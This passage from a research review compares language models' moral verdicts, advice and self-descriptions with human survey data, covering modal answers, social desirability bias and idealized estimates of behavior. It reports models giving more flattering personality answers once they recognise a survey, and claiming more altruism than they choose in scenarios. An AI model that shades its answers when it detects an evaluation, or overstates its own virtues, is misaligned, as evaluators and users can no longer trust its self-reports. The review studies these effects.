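| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 5% |
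| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | 20% |

GPT-4 judged about as many people not at fault as Reddit did, but it often reached different verdicts on the same posts. Its agreement with the top-rated comments was only 0.34 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 and Claude Haiku each scored at least 0.85 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, but much lower for agreement with other models. Because their verdicts are stable but differ between models, the models cannot all be giving the most common human verdict.

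The human verdicts in these comparisons come from people who chose to comment on a forum. Russo and colleagues note that these commenters are unusually comfortable discussing personal matters online, and that the forum's norms are probably Anglo-American. Commenters are therefore a doubtful substitute for the public, but they are closer to the population weighted by how much training text each person wrote, since developers train models on a lot of Reddit text. A model that kept the proportions of views in its training text should do fairly well in these comparisons. The poor results fit the survey evidence that post-training reduces the variety of models' answers, although neither study included a base model.

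### One piece of advice for a divided public

More recent models also settle on one answer. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 2,262 requests for advice, each with two opposed courses of action. For each request, ten people chose the course they thought better. Each model replied 20 times in its own words, with instructions to recommend only one course, and another model classified the replies. The requests concern empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotional control, so many are as much about prudence as morals.

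Even when people were evenly split, more than 91% of a typical model's replies recommended the same course of action. Models from different companies also tended to agree. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models, more than 83% favored the same side on average, even in the most divisive cases. If the replies had been coin tosses, the larger side would have averaged about 62%. The older models in the Reddit study disagreed far more, but they had five verdicts to choose from.

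Taubenfeld and colleagues are concerned that a model advising millions of people will push them all in one direction on questions that divide the public. They do not argue that an assistant should vary its advice to match public opinion. A user who asks twice may reasonably want the same answer.

When at least eight of the ten human judges agreed, small models often matched the majority little more often than chance, and even some of the strongest models chose the opposite course in 15–20% of cases. Some of these apparent errors may reflect the small number of judges. If the public is divided 60/40, ten randomly chosen people will include eight or more from the larger side about 17% of the time.

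That explanation works less well for the most one-sided cases. One user had five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once. In another case, a manager was as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team. Nine of the ten people advised hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it because vulnerability builds trust. Taubenfeld and colleagues found other cases in which models encouraged emotional openness and people preferred composure.

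This kind of openness may be an idealized value that models learned from books and articles about leadership. That is a guess, and it wouldn't explain the trip to Iceland, because few people consider it ideal to spend money they may not have.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when a model reaches the majority's verdict, it may give different reasons. Russo and colleagues used a model to extract the values in each written justification and sorted 3,783 expressions into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's, and nine of the ten were the same for both groups. Autonomy was the most common value for both, at 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

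Much of this difference resembles the effect of a low temperature. Cubing people's shares and rescaling them, as a temperature of one third would do, raises autonomy to about 25% and the top ten values to about 84% (assuming that the other 50 are equally common). But this doesn't explain the models' emphasis on well-being, which accounts for 2.2% of people's mentions and 10.9% of the models'. Cubing would reduce its share to less than 2%, so the emphasis doesn't seem to come from exaggerating what is already common on the forum. Post-training a model to be helpful might produce it, but the study can't test this.

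*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' verdicts and reasons with people's on 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. Three people judged each item, and for three of the five types of item they also chose reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88.3–88.9% of items, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another (88.1%).

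The reasons differed most on items about duties. In one, somebody is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The moral principle people cited most often was keeping promises. The models cited it much less often and put more weight on harm, respect and justice.

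Such differences could matter in cases the test does not cover. A model that objects to broken promises mainly because they are disrespectful might excuse someone who breaks a promise politely.

However, people also disagreed with one another about the reasons. For everyday wrongs, the overlap between the principles chosen by two people averaged 0.42, where 1 means identical choices. The overlap between a person and a model was 0.35, so a model differed from a person only a little more than another person did. The leading models agreed with one another much more, with an overlap of 0.69. As with verdicts, they expressed a narrower range of views than people did. The study had only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, so it is weak evidence of what people in general think. Machidon and colleagues also caution that the reasons a model gives may not be what caused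 its verdict.

### How seriously models take different wrongs

Researchers can also compare moral priorities by asking how wrong various acts are. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, traces moral judgments to intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 brief scenarios from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In one, a teenager laughs at an amputee, which violates care. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year, which violates loyalty. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

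On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The difference was greatest for loyalty. American liberals give more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. The result fits the survey finding that some assistants' answers are closest to those of liberals.

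For almost every developer, the moral ratings of larger and more capable models were further from the American average than those of smaller or earlier ones. One would expect the opposite if a model's ratings simply reflected how well it had learned to predict people. Kirgis suggests that post-training may be responsible, and that loyalty may score low because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward. But the study didn't compare models before and after post-training, and Kirgis calls the findings preliminary because the samples of questions and responses are small.

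Modal values could also produce part of this pattern without any political leaning. Suppose 80% of people rate continuing to use an old rotary phone 0, meaning not at all wrong, and 20% rate it 1. The average is 0.2, but a model that gives the most common answer would rate it 0. It would also rate a grave offence 4 if most people did, even if the human average was 3.7. Most of the models did give breaches of social convention an average rating of about 0, below the human average. Kirgis compared only average ratings, so it is unclear how much of the difference in the other categories comes from models giving the most common answer.

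### Recovering the range of human judgment

Models looked more representative in early results on moral ratings than they do now. *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's ratings of moral scenarios closely tracked Americans' average ratings. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reused 72 of those scenarios and added 72 new versions with morally relevant details changed, such as the person's intention. A representative sample of 727 Americans rated them from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

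Ratings from four models correlated with average human ratings at 0.93 to 0.97, and at 0.97 to 0.98 on the older scenarios alone. These correlations are high, but any model that can distinguish kindness from cruelty will do well on scenarios that include both. A correlation with the average also doesn't reflect disagreement among people, and it doesn't fall if a model's ratings are all too high or too extreme. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, yet its mean squared error was 1.00, so its ratings were typically about a point away from the human average.

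Dillion and colleagues measured how well the models captured disagreement among people by asking each model to rate every scenario 500 times at a temperature of 1. They also asked the models to estimate the human ratings directly, either as the share of people choosing each number or as a mean and standard deviation, which the researchers turned into a bell curve. The table gives the total variation distance between each resulting distribution and the distribution of actual human ratings.

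| Model | Repeated ratings | Stated shares | Stated mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Direct estimates were better for every model. Only GPT-5 did best with stated shares, and Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Asking for a mean and standard deviation was simpler and worked more reliably for the weaker models.

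The comparison is somewhat unfair to repeated questioning because the prompt was for the model's own rating, not a typical American's. One person answering 500 times wouldn't reproduce the country's range of opinion either. But the study also used questions about family life from a survey of 32 countries, with a prompt to answer as a randomly selected participant. On those questions, GPT-4.1's distance from the combined answers of all the countries was still 0.52 with repeated questioning, compared with 0.13 when it stated the shares.

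Models can give more varied verdicts if prompts give them varied values to apply. Russo and colleagues drew sets of values according to how often commenters mentioned them on each topic, and told a model to judge each dilemma by one of these sets. The prompts didn't reveal the human verdicts. The average gap between model and human verdicts fell from 22 percentage points for the pooled models to 8. In the most contested dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5, which seems too good, since even two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided public would typically differ by about 10 points. A test on 300 new dilemmas gave a more believable improvement, from 24 points to 11.

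Models seem able to tell, at least partly, which questions are controversial, so their uniform answers probably have another cause. In the study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5 reported less confidence in its ratings of scenarios on which Americans disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44). Its estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings correlated at 0.53 with the actual values.

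## Whether models present themselves as better than people

Most of the questions so far asked for opinions about policies or other people's conduct. When asked about their own character, people tend to describe themselves too favorably, and a model trained on their self-descriptions might do so as much or more. Its values would then be idealized in the least demanding sense, because they would reflect what people claim about themselves.

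### How psychologists detect flattering answers

One method for detecting whether people present themselves as better than they are asks whether they agree with statements that are too good to be true of almost anyone. The Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960 includes "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake," as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes. Someone who claims many such virtues is probably exaggerating. The method suits models less well, because a developer may really have trained an assistant to admit its mistakes.

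Other methods change the test conditions and check whether the answers change. Researchers can compare anonymous answers with public ones, or make the purpose of a test more or less obvious. They can reverse-code questions, so that "I stay calm" becomes "I don't stay calm," to distinguish self-flattery from a habit of agreeing with everything. They can make people choose between two statements that sound equally good. Researchers have adapted all these methods to models.

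### One question at a time, or twenty

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers varied how many questions each prompt contained, since a longer list makes the test easier to recognize. People generally prefer high scores on four of the traits and a low score on neuroticism, the tendency toward stress and negative feelings. GPT-4's answers became more flattering on all five:

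| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population. When the number of questions increased from one to ten, the change ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. Within each model family, newer and larger models showed a greater change.

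After seeing five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized that they were taking a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 was shown only one question at a time, telling it that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect on its answers as showing it five questions at once. Reverse-coding every question reduced GPT-4's shift to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree with statements may explain part of the shift but not all of it.

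*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) found a similar pattern with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models answered as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly more flattering when the model saw the whole questionnaire than when it saw each question alone. GPT-4o mini's depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

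O'Malley cautions that showing a model more questions does more than reveal the purpose of a test. The longer prompt might also push the model toward clinical language, and a model given only one question without context may default to a middling answer. GPT-4's single-question scores in the table are fairly close to 3, the midpoint, which fits this second possibility. The experiment in which Salecha and colleagues named the survey is better evidence because it changed the model's answers without adding questions.

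### Comparing the claims with people's

A model can present itself more favorably under one prompt than another without presenting itself as better than people. Even when O'Malley's models were given the whole questionnaire, their average anxiety scores were 7.6 to 10.1 out of 21, compared with about 3 in the general population. Their lifestyle scores were close to the human average. The models were role-playing members of the public, whom they apparently portrayed as rather anxious.

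Models compare more favorably with people when they describe themselves. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives GPT-5's average scores over 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire, alongside human averages. GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness against 3.55 for people, 4.27 for agreeableness against 3.66, and 2.11 for neuroticism against 3.04. On these traits and openness, it was 0.8 to 1.6 human standard deviations closer to the desirable end than the average person. Its extraversion was about average.

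These answers may be true. An assistant that patiently answers the same question ten times is arguably more agreeable than most people. Whether its self-description is inflated depends on how it behaves, which a questionnaire can't measure.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, designed a personality test that makes it hard for respondents to flatter themselves. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 personality statements, then paired statements about different traits that had nearly equal ratings, such as "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure," and "Cut others to pieces" with "Dislike myself." Respondents indicate which statement fits them better and by how much, and choosing one over the other does little to make them look good.

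The researchers gave nine models 50 invented characters with known personalities. Each model answered as each character twice, with instructions to be honest the first time and to make the best possible impression the second. They divided the average change in each trait by the standard deviation of the changes across characters. (Their effect sizes are therefore not comparable with those of Salecha and colleagues, who used the spread of scores among people.)

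When the models rated each statement separately, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly toward the desirable end, but only four did with the matched pairs. The pairs still measured personality reasonably well, with a correlation of at least 0.5 between the characters' assigned and measured traits for most models. This correlation was generally lower than with separate ratings, perhaps partly because 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

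The February 2026 study shows that models can flatter a character when asked to, and that the usual questionnaire format does little to prevent this. It doesn't measure how much they flatter without being asked, because it used the supposedly honest answers as its baseline. If those answers were already too flattering, the difference between the two conditions would not include that flattery.

### Disguising what a question measures

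Researchers can also disguise a question's purpose by putting it in a story. In a factorial survey, respondents judge short descriptions of people whose job, sex, religion and other characteristics vary at random. Researchers then use regression to isolate the effect of each characteristic. People are less guarded in such surveys than when asked directly what they think of a group.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four factorial surveys to eleven models and to about 500 people per survey in Germany or the United States. In one survey, respondents imagined being landlords and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points and trans men 0.20 points lower than otherwise identical men who were not trans. A 70-billion-parameter Llama base model responded similarly, rating them 0.18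 and 0.21 points lower. Its post-trained version rated both groups 0.05 points higher than men who were not trans.

The other models were less consistent. Mistral's base model already favored trans applicants, and base models often gave unusable answers. Still, post-trained models tended to favor groups that people rated lower. Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger approved answers learned in post-training, so the stories don't make models less guarded as they do people.

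They support this with two less direct tests, in which the same models still showed stereotypes about other people. For instance, when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, the models' wrong guesses tended to follow the stereotype. This suggests the favorable ratings don't reflect a general preference for these groups. But it doesn't show that the ratings are insincere, because someone can expect a stereotype to be accurate and still think a landlord should ignore it.

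Rewording the questions is another way to disguise them. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) replaced general descriptions with concrete habits. For example, a person who "does a thorough job" became one who reads a document to the last page before signing it. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depended on which value each question was about. With the original wording of a values questionnaire, this share rose from 42% in four base models to 61% in their post-trained versions. With the disguised wording, it was about 45% in both.

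Post-training thus seems to make models answer more consistently when a question makes it obvious which value is at stake. But the evidence comes from only four pairs of models and is suggestive at best, and the pattern did not appear on a personality questionnaire.

### A small shift in almost every model

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of models' answers with people's survey answers. It uses 406 questions from the American National Election Studies, the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and an international study of how people choose between risky options. A language model sorted the questions into six categories, and experts and doctoral researchers checked the results. The tested models then received the demographic profiles of real respondents and answered as those people.

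To measure the shift, the researchers put each question's N options in order from least to most benevolent and gave option i a weight of i/N. If F(i) is the share of the model's answers that choose option i and G(i) is the share of people's, the shift is

Σ (i/N) × (F(i) − G(i)).

A positive result means that the model's answers are more benevolent on average. With four options, a shift of 0.06 is equivalent to 24 people in 100 moving their answers one step toward the benevolent end. The largest possible shift, 0.75, would require everyone to move from the first option to the last.

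Li and colleagues report average shifts of 0.059 on social desirability and 0.066 on harm aversion for 18 models. But their main table lists 23 models and doesn't show which 18 they averaged. The following figures include all 23.

| Category | Average shift | Models with a positive shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harm aversion | 0.068 | 22 |
| Social desirability | 0.062 | 23 |
| Fairness optimism | 0.012 | 17 |
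| Prosociality | 0.011 | 17 |
| Benevolent interpretation | 0.005 | 14 |
| Emotional softening | 0.004 | 10 |

The discrepancy barely affects the result. Every model shifted in the flattering direction on social desirability, and all but Grok 4.1 Fast did so on harm aversion. Scores in the other four categories were close to the human average.

A second measure compares each model answer with a person's answer to the same question. The model gets one point if its answer is more benevolent, half a point for a tie and zero otherwise. The average on social desirability was 0.565, where 0.5 would mean no difference. If 40% of the comparisons were ties, the model's answer would be more benevolent 36.5% of the time and less benevolent 23.5% of the time. Someone reading a single answer would be unlikely to notice the bias.

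The shift is also much smaller than the one Salecha and colleagues found. If people's answers to a four-option question have a standard deviation of 0.9 steps, a shift of 0.06 is about a quarter of a standard deviation, while GPT-4's shift was 1.20 standard deviations. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Salecha and colleagues compared a model with itself under two prompts, while Li and colleagues compared people with models playing respondents. Li and colleagues also simplified the questions before giving them to the models, and even small changes in wording could account for part of such a small difference.

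Sensitive political questions produce larger differences. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer as thousands of invented Americans. On nine questions, the models' answers were on average 12% to 22% of the scale closer to the socially desirable end than people's answers. But on all nine, the answer the researchers classified as desirable was also the more left-wing one. The difference could reflect the political leaning that surveys have found in assistants rather than a tendency to give socially desirable answers. The same problem may affect some of the questions Li and colleagues took from political surveys.

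### Model size, reasoning and prompts

Li and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The shift was close to zero in the smallest model and clearly positive in the largest. It grew fastest for social desirability and fairness optimism. A second family, Qwen2.5, behaved similarly.

The smallest model could score near zero without representing people well, because the measure compares only averages. A model that guesses at random also scores zero on any question where people's answers average to the middle of the scale. Some of the growth may therefore come from larger models understanding the questions better, which they need to do before they can give consistently flattering answers.

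Across models from different developers, those that scored higher on a general knowledge and reasoning test had slightly smaller shifts, but test scores explained only 16% of the variation. Turning on written reasoning reduced the shift in all three models tested but didn't eliminate it. This may be because reasoning gives a model more opportunity to consider the respondent it is playing, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

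Three models shifted most when they answered as themselves, less when they played a respondent, and least when they predicted what that respondent would choose. This agrees with the earlier finding that assistants are better at estimating people's answers than at emulating them. Chapala and colleagues also found that asking about the respondent in the third person reliably reduced the bias in two of their three models. Li and colleagues found that changing the temperature had almost no effect, so the shift doesn't come from sampling only the most likely answer.

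The researchers could remove most of the shift by correcting for the model's default preferences. For each question, they also recorded the probabilities the model gave when the prompt said only that it was a survey respondent. They then calculated

corrected P(a) ∝ P(a | described person) / P(a | unspecified respondent)^α.

For Qwen3-32B, all six categories came close to the human average with α = 0.5, and several fell below it with α = 1. The method's success suggests that much of the shift comes from a default answer that the model carries into every role it plays.

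### Post-training and malicious characters

Li and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes to find out where the shift arises. Post-training made the answers more benevolent at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with the largest change at 32 billion, but slightly less benevolent at 3 billion. This is good evidence that post-training contributes to the shift, since both versions of each model share the same pre-training. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and the results for the small base models are uncertain because these models perform poorly on multiple-choice questions.

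The researchers also rewrote the respondents' profiles to make them antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. When three post-trained models played these characters, their answers became less benevolent on fairness optimism, emotional softening and benevolent interpretation. On social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion, however, the models never scored below the average for real people, and the malicious profiles sometimes made their answers slightly more benevolent.

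Li and colleagues conclude that the models have lost some of their ability to imitate less benevolent people. The result is striking because a model told to play a bad person should easily score below the average respondent. But Li and colleagues didn't give the malicious profiles to base models, so they can't show that post-training removed an ability the models once had. The flattering answers on social desirability could also be realistic portrayals, since a selfish and manipulative person might well claim to be honest and generous in a survey. That explanation works less well for harm aversion.

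### What models claim and what they choose

If models inflate their self-descriptions, they should claim more virtue than they show. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) tested this with altruism in 24 models. Each model rated itself on 15 statements and then chose between helping oneself and helping others in 17 scenarios, three times each. In one scenario, somebody with $100 must either keep or donate all of it. In another, the choice is to wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger.

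On a scale from 0 to 100%, the 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen of them rated themselves at least five percentage points higher than the rate at which they chose it. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89% and choosing the altruistic option 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81% and chose it 85% of the time, and the smallest Llama model also understated its altruism.

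The 12-point average gap is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. The first is a position on a rating scale, where 77.5% corresponds to 5.65 out of 7. The second is a share of choices, which depends on how demanding the choices are. A generous person could sincerely rate herself 5.65 out of 7 and still decline to donate her last $100 or swim out to a drowning stranger. With easier choices, the gap might have disappeared. In a pilot version that offered a balanced option, every model chose that option every time.

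Andric also framed the choices as advice to a friend, to discourage evasive answers, but advising a friend not to risk drowning isn't really selfish. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have had a smaller gap. The differences between models are more informative than the average, since all of them answered the same questions. Models that claimed more altruism tended to show somewhat more (correlation 0.36), but with 24 models this could easily be chance.

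Other work also finds only a weak connection between self-description and behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 post-trained models' personality scores with their behavior in tasks such as a gambling game and a test of whether they gave in to a user who disagreed with them. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed how often they gave in. The largest Qwen model did best, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

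Song and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they measured both kinds of change in the same base and post-trained models. Besides the questionnaires, they used 104 real requests from chatbot users and people seeking advice, each with five possible replies. Human raters had judged which values the replies expressed. The researchers then calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply.

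Post-training raised the questionnaire scores for benevolence, concern for all people and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on scales of five or six points. The probability scores for replies expressing the same values did not change on average, rising in seven comparisons and falling in five. People's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so the requests and the questionnaires were measuring related things. But the models didn't write these replies, and their own replies might have become kinder in ways that a fixed set couldn't capture.

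### Where the flattery comes from

The idea that post-training rewards kindness has the most direct support. Post-training made answers more flattering at four of the five Qwen2.5 sizes and in nearly all of the comparisons by Song and colleagues. Han and colleagues found that post-trained models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than six base models did. Both versions of each model had the same pre-training, so the pre-training text alone can't explain these differences.

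The training text probably still matters, because a model can't give the answer that people admire unless it has learned which answer that is. If the persona selection model is right, an assistant's favorable descriptions of itself could also come from flattering portrayals of characters in the text, even if no rater rewarded them. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't show whether the cause was these characters or a direct reward for kind answers, because both would produce the same difference.

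It is less clear whether training on human text alone makes a model's answers flattering. The comparisons show that base models give less flattering answers than assistants, but not that those answers describe people accurately. A base model that continues a questionnaire may well reproduce the self-praise of people who posted their own answers.

The human baseline is a problem for all of these comparisons, because people flatter themselves in surveys too. O'Malley cites evidence that people understate their weight and drug use and overstate their use of contraception. Suppose 80% of people say they would return a lost wallet, 60% actually would, and a model playing them says yes 85% of the time. The model's measured bias is five percentage points, but it overstates people's honesty by 25 points. A model that said yes 80% of the time would have no measured bias but would still overstate their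 honesty by 20 points.

People's flattering survey answers therefore can't explain why models give even more flattering ones. But because people flatter themselves in surveys, the small shift found by Li and colleagues probably understates how far models' answers are from people's actual conduct, at least on questions about behavior. Many of the 406 questions ask about attitudes instead, and those answers often can't be checked against conduct.

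## How models describe other people's habits and motives

A model that describes itself too favorably might still describe other people accurately, so whether models idealize people in general is a separate question. The answer matters to anyone who asks an assistant how much other people drink or why a colleague filed a complaint.

### What people call normal

People mix facts with ideals when they describe one another. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found in 2017 that the amount of something people call normal tends to lie between what they consider average and what they consider ideal. A later study by Bear and others asked participants for the first number that came to mind. For the hours of television a person watches in a day, that number averaged 2.9, between the 3.4 hours participants thought was average and the 1.6 they thought was ideal. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik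 and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the figures for 39 habits and social statistics. The first number is on the ideal side of the average for 28 of them.

Some of this shift may come from picturing a typical person rather than from ideals. If nine drivers honk once a week and the tenth honks 20 times, the average is 2.9, but a typical driver honks once. Someone who pictures a typical driver will give a number below the average. Because the ideal amount of honking is also low, the answer will look idealized.

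To separate the two explanations, Bear and colleagues invented an activity called "flubbing". They showed 1,200 people 100 amounts of it, each with a health grade. When the grades favored large amounts, the first number that came to mind was higher than people's estimate of the average, and when they favored small amounts it was lower. When the grades favored the middle, there was no significant difference. The formula that best fitted the answers was

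P(x) ∝ f(x) × exp(v(x)),

where f(x) is how common an amount is and v(x) is how good it is. Rewards change a model's answers during post-training by a formula of the same form. A model could therefore acquire this tilt from rewards, or from text by people who already have it.

### A model that answers "three"

Sivaprasad and colleagues put 36 of the human study's questions to GPT-4, using separate prompts to ask for the average, the ideal and a first number. For 24 of the questions, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. The researchers took this as evidence that models mix facts and ideals as people do, but the numbers seem to support a different conclusion.

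| Question | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Times a person checks a phone in a day | 79.4 | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Dollars a person cheats on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Calories a person eats in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |

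GPT-4's first number was between 2 and 6 for 32 of the 36 questions, whatever the scale, and at a temperature of zero all the first numbers were between 2 and 4. A diet of 3.7 calories counts as a shift toward the ideal because it is below 2,400. GPT-4's ideal was lower than its average for 30 of the questions, so a program that always answered 3 would be on the ideal side in 26 cases, compared with 24 for GPT-4. This experiment therefore can't show that GPT-4 idealizes people.

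GPT-4 may have picked a small number regardless of the subject. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces post-trained models' poor imitation of survey respondents to a general fault in how the models pick single answers.

The default also undermines the conclusion that GPT-4's ideals differ from people's. Sivaprasad and colleagues inferred this from how far each first number had shifted from the average toward the ideal. Across the questions, GPT-4's shifts had almost no correlation with people's (−0.02). But if GPT-4's first number is about 3 regardless of the question, the correlation would probably be near zero even if its ideals matched people's.

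The ideals that GPT-4 stated directly are better evidence, and they were stricter than people's. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the 36 questions, whereas people's average ideal was zero for only one. For underage drinking among high-school students, people's average ideal was 14%. Counting zeros exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a single answer above zero keeps the human average above zero.

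GPT-4's estimates of average behavior were not especially flattering. It estimated that 67% of students cheat on an exam and that a person swears 80 times a day, while people guessed 33% and about 9 times. If GPT-4 idealizes people's habits, it does so when the question doesn't specify what kind of number to give.

### A larger test with plainer questions

The later version of the paper, published as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), covers 500 subjects, including homework and graffiti. It replaces the request for a first number with a plain question, such as "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" GPT-4 gave different values for the average and the ideal on 444 subjects. For 304 of these (68%), its answer to the plain question was on the ideal side of the average.

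A complete question makes a default of 3 less likely, but the overall count doesn't rule it out. The count is also consistent with GPT-4 describing a typical person, who honks, litters and collects parking tickets less than the average. A similarly strong shift on topics where the ideal is higher than the average, such as exercise, would be more informative.

A smaller experiment in the same paper offers some evidence of this. GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate differed from its stated average in the direction of its stated ideal. In four of those cases, both the ideal and the estimate were longer than the average, which a tendency to give small numbers can't explain. However, GPT-4 often gave averages that ended in a half, such as 12.5 weeks, and then gave 12 weeks as both the ideal and the estimate, so some of the shifts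 may just be rounding.

The table compares base and post-trained models on the plain questions. It gives the share of subjects on which each model's answer was on the ideal side.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

The share should be about 50% if there is no tilt toward the ideal. In four of the five pairs, the base model's share exceeds 50% by at least half as much as its post-trained version's does. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the tilt seems to come from pre-training and that post-training strengthens it, although they also list its origin as an open question. Their conclusion holds only if the shift is a real tilt toward ideals, since a base model could equally have learned to describe the typical person. The two figures for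 Llama 3 8B also match figures for two unrelated Mistral models to three decimal places, which may be a coincidence or an error in the table.

### The invented hobby

The best evidence comes from a variant of the flubbing experiment. Sivaprasad and colleagues told models about a hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours 100 people spent on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each figure had a grade from A+ to D−. In one version, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible, and high figures got the best grades. In another, doctors warned of serious health risks, and low figures got the best grades. A control version gave the best grades to figures near the mean. The models then picked a "sample number" of hours, 100 times in each version.

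| Model | Middle is best | More is better | Less is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.5 | 46.7 | 35.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.5 | 46.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2 | 54.0 | 46.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.8 | 54.2 | 46.9 |

This design avoids both problems with the earlier questions. If GPT-4 defaulted to small numbers, it would have done so in the control version too, but its answers there stayed close to 45. In a bell curve, the typical person is also the average person, so picturing a typical glubber wouldn't move the answer. GPT-4's answers didn't shift significantly when the grades were random or absent. When the researchers used means as high as 545, GPT-4's number was still above the mean when more was better and below it when less was better, by 1 to 44 hours.

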